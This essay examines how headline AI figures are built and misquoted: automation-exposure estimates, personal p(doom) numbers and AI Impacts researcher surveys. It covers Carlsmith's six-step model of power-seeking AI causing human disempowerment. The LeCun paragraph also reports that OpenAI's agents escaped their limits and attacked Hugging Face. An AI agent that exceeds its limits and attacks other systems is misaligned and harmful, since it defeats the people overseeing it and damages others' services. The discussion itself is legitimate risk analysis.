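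Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability. The other two teams used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, so a bookkeeper who spent half the week with clients could get a lower probability than one who only entered figures. The argument for this is that many people in high-risk occupations also do tasks that are hard to automate.

Osborne and Frey accept that this has merits but doubt that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain a drop from 47 to 14 percent. Even if they vary, companies can simplify work to suit a machine. Farm labourers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. Osborne and Frey also object that the Mannheim model includes sex, education and income, so that a female taxi driver with a PhD is rated at lower risk than a man who has driven for decades.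 They point out, in reply to the OECD, that their model is better at predicting labels it was not trained on, though this again tests only agreement with the original group.

Coelli and Borland severely criticize the 47 percent figure, but they also doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain the 9 percent. The survey data sorts people into only 39 broad occupational groups, and they think this accounts for much of the gap between the two figures. Suppose half the workers in a group have jobs with an automation probability of 0.95 and the other half have jobs with a probability of 0.35. Counted separately, half the workers are at high risk. If a model can't distinguish the two halves, it assigns everyone about 0.65 and counts no one as high risk.

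In the OECD's results, 32 percent of jobs fall just below the 70 percent cut-off, with a probability of automation between 50 and 70 percent, and the median job is at 48 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 50 percent raises the OECD figure from 14 to 46 percent and Frey and Osborne's from 47 to 64 percent. The larger estimate is more than three times the smaller at the higher cut-off, but only 1.4 times at the lower one. The comparison is loose, because the OECD average covers countries as different as Norway (6 percent) and Slovakia (33 percent). Still, if a minister hears that experts put the share anywhere from 9 to 47 percent, that range mostly reflects statistical choices, since the estimates all rest on the same expert view of what machines can do.

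### How the figure spread

By August 2019 the study had more than 4,100 citations on Google Scholar. Coelli and Borland list researchers who applied its probabilities to jobs in Australia, Britain, Finland, Germany, Japan, Norway, Singapore and South Africa. One of the Australian papers came from the government's Office of the Chief Economist. The World Bank's 2016 *World Development Report* covered 40 developing countries. Using the probabilities abroad assumes that a job involves the same tasks everywhere, but they are based on ratings of American work.

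Michael Handel wrote in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics that the 47 percent figure and similar claims led to congressional hearings and government reports. He describes the jobs as being at risk "between 2010 and 2030", which is more precise than anything Frey and Osborne wrote. They used employment data from 2010 and gave the timeframe as "perhaps a decade or two".

Critics of the study also dropped its qualifications. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has long argued that the study is wrong. ITIF's *Unfortunately, Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017) complains that virtually any article on technology and jobs cites it. Five years later, ITIF's *Oops* restated the finding as an estimate that 47 percent of jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology over the next 20 years". Critics have their own reason to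 leave out qualifications, since doing so makes a claim easier to refute.

Some users were more careful. The Atlanta Fed's *Opportunity Occupations and the Future of Work* (2020) warns that both methods and estimates vary widely. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) uses the scores in a model of how displaced workers move between occupations, which produces about a decade of higher unemployment. This is a legitimate scenario as long as readers remember that the automation is an assumption. Readers of pandemic scenarios have often forgotten that the death tolls depend on assumptions too.

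### How it fared

Employment data can't refute the 47 percent, because Frey and Osborne never estimated how many of the exposed jobs would be lost. A direct test would check whether machines can now do all the tasks of the high-risk occupations. Employment data can still show whether jobs with high scores did worse than the rest, which matters to officials.

Coelli and Borland found that employment in high-risk occupations at first grew more slowly, by about 7.4 percent between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9 percent in other occupations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Across the full range of scores, higher scores were more clearly linked to slower growth. But an older method, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual, predicted the changes about as well without the scores. The number of personal care aides, an occupation the algorithm scored at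 0.74, grew from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

ITIF also found only a modest link, with a correlation of 0.26 between risk scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021. Employment grew 16.4 percent among insurance underwriters, who ranked near the top for risk, and fell 8.9 percent among recreational therapists, who ranked lowest.

*Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Chicago Fed working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), examined 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. Average employment fell by 3 percent in the high-risk group and 6 percent in the moderate group, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk group. Employment among telemarketers, who had the highest score of all 702 occupations, fell by 51 percent.

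These averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size. Employment of fashion models, who have a score of 0.98, grew by 131 percent. Without them, the high-risk group's average is a fall of about 6 percent, the same as the moderate group's. The 70 occupations come from lists of the jobs where Microsoft's Copilot assistant is most and least useful, so they are not a random sample. The pandemic also falls in the middle of the period. The safest reading is that low-risk jobs did better and that the scores didn't distinguish moderate-risk jobs from high-risk ones. Broady and colleagues warn policymakers against treating exposure scores as a forecast of job loss.

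Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, compares the prospect of mass job loss with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of modest change. Employment data for 2010 to 2023 strongly supports the projections, and Handel finds little evidence of mass displacement. This is the best evidence against reading the 47 percent figure as a forecast.

Handel's earlier article gives reasons why exposure can far exceed job losses. Automating part of a warehouse can make online shopping cheaper, and the extra orders may create more warehouse jobs overall even though each building needs fewer people. Employers may also move workers to other tasks. Some estimates count about three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million drive heavy trucks, and some of those deliver cement and never make the long highway trips that suit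 the technology.

However, data that ends in 2023 can show little about the effects of ChatGPT and its successors. The economist Gad Levanon argues that studies finding no effect from AI may rely on exposure scores too poor to detect one. Customer service jobs in the United States grew by 3.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and shrank by 4.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. AI may not be the only cause, but the case shows that the ranking behind the 47 percent, which Frey and Osborne made in 2013 for jobs that existed in 2010, is out of date. They put customer service representatives at 0.55, too low to be counted in the 47 percent. They put writers at 0.04, among the safest, because they expected creative work to resist automation for decades. Broady and colleagues think AI has since overcome much of that barrier.

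### Newer headline numbers

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's Democratic minority staff on the US Senate's labor committee published an estimate that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. This goes much further than Frey and Osborne's estimate because it sets a deadline and refers to jobs lost. The staff used ChatGPT to estimate, from the government's occupational descriptions, how much of each occupation's work AI would displace. Frey and Osborne could at least check their algorithm against labels it had not seen. A chatbot is also trained on many articles that repeat the 47 percent figure, so its answers are hardly independent of it.

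The economist Christos Makridis describes the Senate report as predicting that AI "will destroy millions of U.S. jobs", replacing the report's "could" with "will". His main complaint is that many such claims rest on projections or thought experiments rather than observed changes in the economy, and that complaint is sound.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Unlike an exposure estimate, this is a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, because its window closes in 2030.

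Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* finds the evidence of AI's effect on jobs inconclusive so far and considers it premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups of workers. Fortune (2026) quotes a Yale Budget Lab report that calls anxiety about AI's effect on today's jobs "largely speculative". Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, whose full title ends with the words "for now", examines changes in the labour market since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

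It is hard to decide which job losses to blame on AI. Fortune notes that Amazon has announced more than 30,000 job cuts since October 2025 while expanding its work on AI, but the company attributes the cuts to an effort to reduce bureaucracy. Testing Amodei's forecast also requires defining an entry-level job and deciding when one counts as eliminated. If companies stop hiring graduates but keep their current staff, half of those jobs could disappear without showing up in a count of layoffs.

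## Judging a risk percentage given by one person

Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs will prove right or wrong by 2030, although the counting will be difficult. Nobody can check a stated chance of human extinction that way. If extinction happens, no one will be left to check the number, and if it doesn't, a person who said 20 percent can point out that they gave survival an 80 percent chance. Readers can judge such a number, informally known as a p(doom), only by looking at what the speaker meant and how they arrived at it. Several of the most quoted figures began as quick answers to an interviewer.

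### Hinton's 10 to 20 percent

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on it. His range of 10 to 20 percent is probably the most repeated personal estimate of AI risk, but the outcome he applies it to keeps changing.

| Date | Figure | Outcome and period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Over 50% privately, 10 to 20% publicly | "Existential threat", no period | Allowance for other people's opinions |
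| December 2024 | 10 to 20% | Extinction within three decades | None reported |
| June 2025 | 10 to 20% | AI wipes us out, no period | "Just gut" |
| July 2025 | About 20% | AI kills everyone within 20 years | Interviewer's figure, which Hinton accepted as a gut feeling |
| September 2026 | 10% | AI kills everyone, within about ten years | Another person's figure, which Hinton found reasonable |

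As the first row shows, Hinton's public figure is lower than his own estimate. In a recorded session with the AI evaluation group METR, he said that he thought the risk was more than 50 percent but didn't say so because other people thought it was less. Taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he said, 10 to 20 percent seemed plausible. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, quotes the "more than 50 percent" and leaves out the rest, while newspapers usually print only the lower range. Deferring to informed colleagues is sensible, but anyone who averages Hinton's public figure with those of his colleagues counts the colleagues' opinions twice.

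Hinton explained the number differently a year later. In the podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called it "just gut". He said the truth lay somewhere between the views of Yann LeCun, who thinks people will always stay in control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is sure AI would kill everyone, but he didn't know where. He also mentioned human ingenuity and the hope that enough research will produce AI that never wants to harm us. The 10 to 20 percent therefore seems to assume a serious effort at safety, so nobody should cite it to argue that the effort is unnecessary.

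The podcast's own blurb for The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025) described the risk less carefully, as "a real 20% chance" of human extinction. A month later, in the conversation published as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20 percent over 20 years. Hinton said "More or less, yes" and added that all such numbers are gut feelings.

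The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported a change in Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that had barely taken place. Hinton had already given the same range in June, and he began his answer with "Not really" when the BBC asked whether he had revised his earlier estimate of one in ten.

Hinton's expected timing, however, has changed a lot. According to *“AI教父”辛顿*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. If his 10 percent now covers ten years instead of 30, the yearly risk has roughly tripled even though the 10 percent hasn't changed. In the same interview he said that nobody knows how to make a reasonable estimate, though he thought 1 percent would be silly.

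### Four other well-known figures

In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. His estimate included AI systems going wrong by themselves, people or countries misusing them, and AI provoking conflict, but he gave no time frame. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

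Axios explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes "badly" to include serious misuse and threats to the systems society depends on, which is closer to Amodei's 2023 definition. Amodei gave the other 75 percent to things going "really, really well", leaving nothing for outcomes in between, so he probably wasn't dividing the possibilities carefully. He may have become more worried since 2023, or he may just have found one number easier to say on stage than a range.

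Elon Musk's figure is partly based on Hinton's. In March 2024 Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent, and that the good outcome was more likely. In early 2025 he gave a 20 percent chance of annihilation. He offered no method either time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says he puts the risk "as high as 20%", giving only the top of the range and leaving out the reference to Hinton.

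In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 percent, and he explained how he got there. He started from a 50 percent chance that AI reaches human level within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI or people then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. He gave humanity perhaps a 50 percent chance of holding off such attacks. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives a minimum of 12.5 percent, and the result reaches 20 percent if the middle step is 80 percent. The estimate is rough, but a listener who disagrees can say which step is wrong. By October 2025 Bengio was instead arguing that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That argument depends much less on the estimate than on how much risk people should tolerate.

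Lists of p(doom) figures usually put LeCun below 0.01 percent, with the remark that an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. This is closer to a dismissal than an estimate, and it doesn't specify a time period. His arguments are more informative, because evidence can count for or against them. Thompson, who had spoken to him the day before interviewing Hinton, summarized his view: current AI has no model of the world, can't plan, and would turn against people only if someone designed it to. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replies to critics by pointing out that people once dismissed rogue AI agents that talk to each other as science fiction. OpenAI's agents have since escaped their limits and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This is evidence against the claim that AI can't plan, but nobody can tell from it whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent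 or 20 percent.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a much more considered estimate. Carlsmith asks how likely certain AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and they can make plans and understand what power would let them do. Carlsmith splits the question into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

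| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
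| This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent, but small disagreements about the steps can change it a lot. Subtracting ten percentage points from each of the first five steps lowers the total to 1.8 percent, and adding ten points to each raises it to 12 percent. Two readers who made these changes might think they broadly agree with Carlsmith and with each other, yet their totals differ by a factor of almost seven. Carlsmith's own low and high settings gave totals from about 0.1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 percent, and doubling one of the 40 percent steps would be enough to do this.

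Splitting a forecast into steps can also introduce errors. People are often reluctant to put any step above 90 percent, and multiplying six cautious answers can give a final probability that is far too low. The later steps are also hard to estimate because each assumes the earlier ones have happened. By the fifth, a reader must imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage because its makers couldn't control it, then judge how that world, rather than today's, would cope.

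Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that when the steps in a chain are uncertain by factors of ten or more, a few combinations of high values can dominate the average, so a typical result can look reassuring when the average doesn't. Bates's best estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6 percent, and he finds it more likely than not that the risk is below 3 percent. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention should still look at the average, because most of the expected harm comes from the rare high-risk cases.

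Carlsmith's 5 percent total covers only one way AI could lead to disaster, so someone could accept it and also accept Amodei's 25 percent, which includes misuse and war. Carlsmith's estimates for each step are guesses too, but a critic can dispute a specific step, which isn't possible with Hinton's range.

### Should these numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of the estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that when a government limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, it has to be able to justify the decision to the people whose freedom it limits. A forecaster can persuade a skeptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor find none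 of these for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers can use records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which records they choose. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these show whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend drawn from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

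Astronomers have a usable theory of asteroid risk. They have seen thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Carlsmith's chain doesn't provide one, because it organizes his judgments without testing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record is a poor test of whether a forecaster overestimates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent, and so vastly overestimates a one-in-a-million risk. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another,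 to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

Those numbers depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule, with the other assumptions unchanged. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true chance below 1 percent. But 100,000 is still far more questions than any individual is likely to answer, so the objection still holds, though less strongly.

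A forecaster's past predictions are little help in judging a risk percentage, as Hinton's record illustrates. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he now says he was wrong by about a factor of three. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, says that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. But whether Hinton was right about hospital staffing is weak evidence about extinction.

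Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on these particular estimates of AI risk, but they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. Some replies overlook this. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), for example, accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian thinking, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

Governments can't avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and reduce the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values the catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2 percent (20 billion divided by a tenth of 100 trillion). A government that accepts these inputs but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower than that, even if no official has named a figure. It also doesn't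 need to know whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent, because the rule is worth its cost either way.

Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. They answer, in effect, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a serious principle, but it's a political view, and better forecasting wouldn't settle whether it's right. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is what needs permission will put the burden of proof on those who want to build it.

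Numbers can also reveal disagreements and mistakes that are hard to see in words. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a hypothetical skeptic who puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10 percent. The skeptic sees a 1 percent chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person sees an 80 percent chance of the attack, and would raise their estimate only to 10.2 percent. Part of their disagreement is therefore about whether such an attack will happen, which both could watch for.

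The skeptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of learning that the risk is one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the skeptic claims to believe. The mistake is presumably accidental, but it supports the essay's case, because nobody could have caught it if the skeptic had only called the risk negligible.

However, people can interpret the same percentage differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They are right that a personal percentage carries no authority by itself, and that nobody can currently show that 10 percent is better supported than 3. This is a good reason not to put Hinton's number into a cost-benefit formula as if someone had measured it, but a weaker reason to ignore rough estimates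 when most of the range would lead to the same decision.

### What speakers stand to gain

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10 percent. Axios reports that many people saw the statement, made weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Claiming that a product might end the world suggests that it is powerful, but the claim also invites regulation and lawsuits, so the commercial motive is less clear than critics suggest.

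Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, and Coxon sees the pressure working the other way, toward understatement. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully with the press to sound reasonable, but express fear in private. Hinton's admission to METR fits this pattern, though he had already left the industry. The 凤凰网 report attributes the figure of over 10 percent to Coxon, not Hubinger, so within days it had been attributed to two different people.

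Low figures deserve the same suspicion. In September 2026 Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, told CBS that there was a 0 percent chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that the AI labs themselves don't claim zero. A forecaster scored by the widely used logarithmic rule would also avoid zero, because the penalty for giving 0 percent to something that then happens is infinite. Huang's claim only runs to 2030, which makes it much easier to defend than a zero for the next few decades. He calls Hinton's figure "not grounded on science", which is true, but his own figure has the same problem.

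A speaker's interests aren't only financial. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people with a high p(doom) are more inclined to take up forecasting, and they describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber where a high figure can signal commitment. Researchers who have spent their careers building AI, on the other hand, have reason to hope that the risk is small. These interests are a reason to ask how a speaker reached their number, but they can't show that it is wrong or by how much.

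### Declining to give a number

An expert who has no basis for a percentage can reasonably refuse to give one. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called extinction from AI a risk that deserved global priority without giving a figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor praise its bluntness while rejecting its conclusion. Hinton has partly moved away from giving a number. In October 2026 he said that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. His comparison still depends on the 10 percent figure, which a bus company could estimate from crash records but which has no comparable records behind it for AI.

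Refusing to give a percentage has drawbacks. An interviewer may supply one instead, as Thompson did, and the speaker can sound alarmed or relaxed without committing to anything that others could question.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes keeping the numbers but separating evidence from ignorance. If someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, they know that between one and four of the six sides have a star. Asked for a single probability of rolling a star, they might say one in three, based on the sides they have seen. Lohn calls the lower limit, one in six, belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The upper limit, four in six, is plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome from 1.

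An expert's 25 percent chance of catastrophe can be ambiguous in the same way. It might mean 25 percent certainty that the catastrophe will happen and 75 percent certainty that it won't. It might also mean 0.1 percent certainty that it will, 0.3 percent that it won't, and 99.6 percent ignorance, since 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. The expert claims to know far more in the first case than in the second. A minister can't use Lohn's scheme to decide how much to spend when belief is 0.1 percent and plausibility is 99.7 percent, but the scheme does make clear that the expert's estimate doesn't settle the question either. Lohn would have officials also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

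## Reading the headline result of an expert survey

A survey collects hundreds of guesses instead of one, but its result still depends on whom the researchers ask, how they word the questions and how they summarize the answers. The most repeated survey result on AI risk is that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of human extinction. It comes from *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group lists ten pieces that cited the survey, five of them in the *New York Times*.

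### Where the "half" comes from

AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It got 738 replies, some of them incomplete, a response rate of 17 percent. One question told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 people who answered this question, 48 percent (about 270) gave the worst outcome a chance of at least 10 percent, a result often reported as "half".

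The median answer was 5 percent, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero. An editor could have used either figure for the headline.

The popular version changes nearly every part of the result. It attributes the respondents' answers to AI researchers in general, and it drops the assumption that someone builds HLMI. It also presents extinction as the outcome, though the question gave it only as an example.

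Another result in the survey is closer to the popular claim. AI Impacts asked 162 of the respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of them gave 10 percent or more. But they were a much smaller group, and the question still covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

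### Ten answers and five summaries

Suppose ten researchers give the chance of a catastrophe as 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80 percent.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Mean | 14.8% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% |
| Share giving more than 10% | 30% |
| Share giving zero | 20% |

The one answer of 80 percent accounts for more than half of the mean. Without it, the mean falls to 7.6 percent, while the median stays at 5 percent. If one of the two people who said 5 percent had said 10, a journalist could write that half the group sees at least a 10 percent chance.

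The best summary depends on its purpose. The median describes a typical respondent, and a few extreme answers can't move it far. But an official who thinks each of the ten respondents is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the combined probability is then the average of their answers. The share of respondents above a cut-off is the least useful for decisions, since it can count 10 percent and 80 percent as the same answer.

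AI Impacts has asked about "extremely bad" outcomes in three published surveys, and the median was 5 percent each time. The mean rose from 9 percent in 2016 to 14 percent in 2022, then fell back to 9 percent in 2023. Part of the rise came from a small group of very worried respondents. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the share who gave the worst outcome at least a 50 percent chance grew from 3 to 9 percent between the first two surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, so the headline wording changed from "half" to "over a third" even though the median stayed the same.

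Small slips in wording matter because so many people answer in round numbers. In the ten answers above, "at least 10 percent" describes four people and "more than 10 percent" describes three. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, uses "at least" in its abstract and "greater than" in one later passage for the same results. IFLScience quoted the later passage and also reported a "mean prediction" of 5 percent for extinction. That figure was the median; the means were about three times as high.

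### What the 2023 survey asked about extinction

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts and its partners contacted researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, and offered them $50 each. The survey received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Nearly all respondents answered the question about long-run outcomes, and each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction. The answers appear in the paper and in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

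| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that HLMI, if it exists, has "extremely bad" effects "(e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the second question, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

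Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The 51 percent must come from the question about control, because it is the only one with a median as high as 10 percent. The 2023 survey can therefore still be cited for the claim that "half" of respondents gave at least 10 percent, but only for that question.

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. When the same pattern appeared in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be chance, since different people answered the two questions. Chance is a poor explanation for 2023, when the samples were much larger and the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). A more convincing explanation,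 which AI Impacts also suggested, is that people often judge a specific story to be more likely than a general one because it is easier to picture.

The means for the first two questions are also hard to reconcile. Nearly everyone would call extinction or permanent disempowerment an extremely bad outcome, and the first question assumes that HLMI exists, so its mean should be at least as high as the second question's, but it is much lower. Dividing 100 percent among five outcomes may have lowered respondents' estimates for the worst one, or a question solely about extinction may have raised their estimates. The survey can't show which format better reflects what respondents believe.

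All three extinction questions include disempowerment, so a researcher could answer 30 percent without expecting anyone to die. Yet Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sums up the January 2024 headlines as reporting a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its lead researcher, Katja Grace, agrees that the survey can't separate extinction from disempowerment and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. She chose the broader wording to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity's future. She also sees some signs that literal extinction makes up only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

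### How wording moves a date by decades

The survey's dates depend even more on how the question is framed. Half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities framing, which gives chances of 10, 50 and 90 percent and asks for the year that matches each. The other half got the fixed-years framing, which gives periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and asks for the chance within each.

Adamczewski went back to the raw answers and found that people asked when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years. People asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30 percent, and their median reached 50 percent only for the 40-year period. AI Impacts assigned the two framings at random, so the difference comes from the framing rather than the people who answered.

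The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. The processed answers to one put a 50 percent chance of HLMI at 17 years away, or about 2040, and the answers to the other put it at 34 years, or about 2057. AI Impacts doesn't know which framing is more accurate, so it weights them equally to get the published date of 2047. VentureBeat's headline reported this as a 50 percent chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years.

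The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 when the survey asked about machines doing every task (HLMI), but 2116, 69 years later, when it asked about every occupation (full automation of labour). The gap was even wider in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The questions also differ in other ways. Before answering the one about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would actually replace workers, although both questions included an instruction not to. AI Impacts doesn't know which explanation is right.

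### From three answers to one curve

The analysts fit a curve, called a gamma distribution, to only three points from each person's answers, for example a 10 percent chance in 5 years, 50 percent in 20 and 90 percent in 50. The headline date is the year when the average of all the curves reaches 50 percent.

If three people put the chance of a milestone by 2047 at 10, 45 and 95 percent, the average is 50 percent and the group's date is 2047, although none of them gave even odds for that year. Forecasts of the full automation of labour were similarly divided. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 the answers form two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100 percent. Many respondents were close to certain and disagreed with each other, but "Experts give a 50 percent chance by 2116" makes them sound unsure.

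Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities would be much worse, because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for when HLMI becomes 90 percent likely is therefore about 457,000 years, and one "never" in every 220 answers would be enough to produce a mean that large.

The curves can also misrepresent individuals. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. In one case Adamczewski shows, someone gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, cutting the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Such bad fits are a minority, and the group's result hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every point.

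The choice between mean and median matters more. Adamczewski pools the answers on tasks and occupations, takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and gets a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is much surer that a chart should show how far the respondents disagree. In his analysis, the middle half put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1 and 60 percent.

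The published charts make it easy to miss how widely the individual forecasts differ. The shaded band around the average curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it is narrow because the sample was large (1,714 people). A band wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

### Who answered, and whether the questions were loaded

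Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted replied, so the result could be heavily biased. Without information about the rest, the share of all those contacted who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance could be anywhere from about 6 to 91 percent. Any narrower estimate depends on evidence that the researchers who replied resemble those who didn't.

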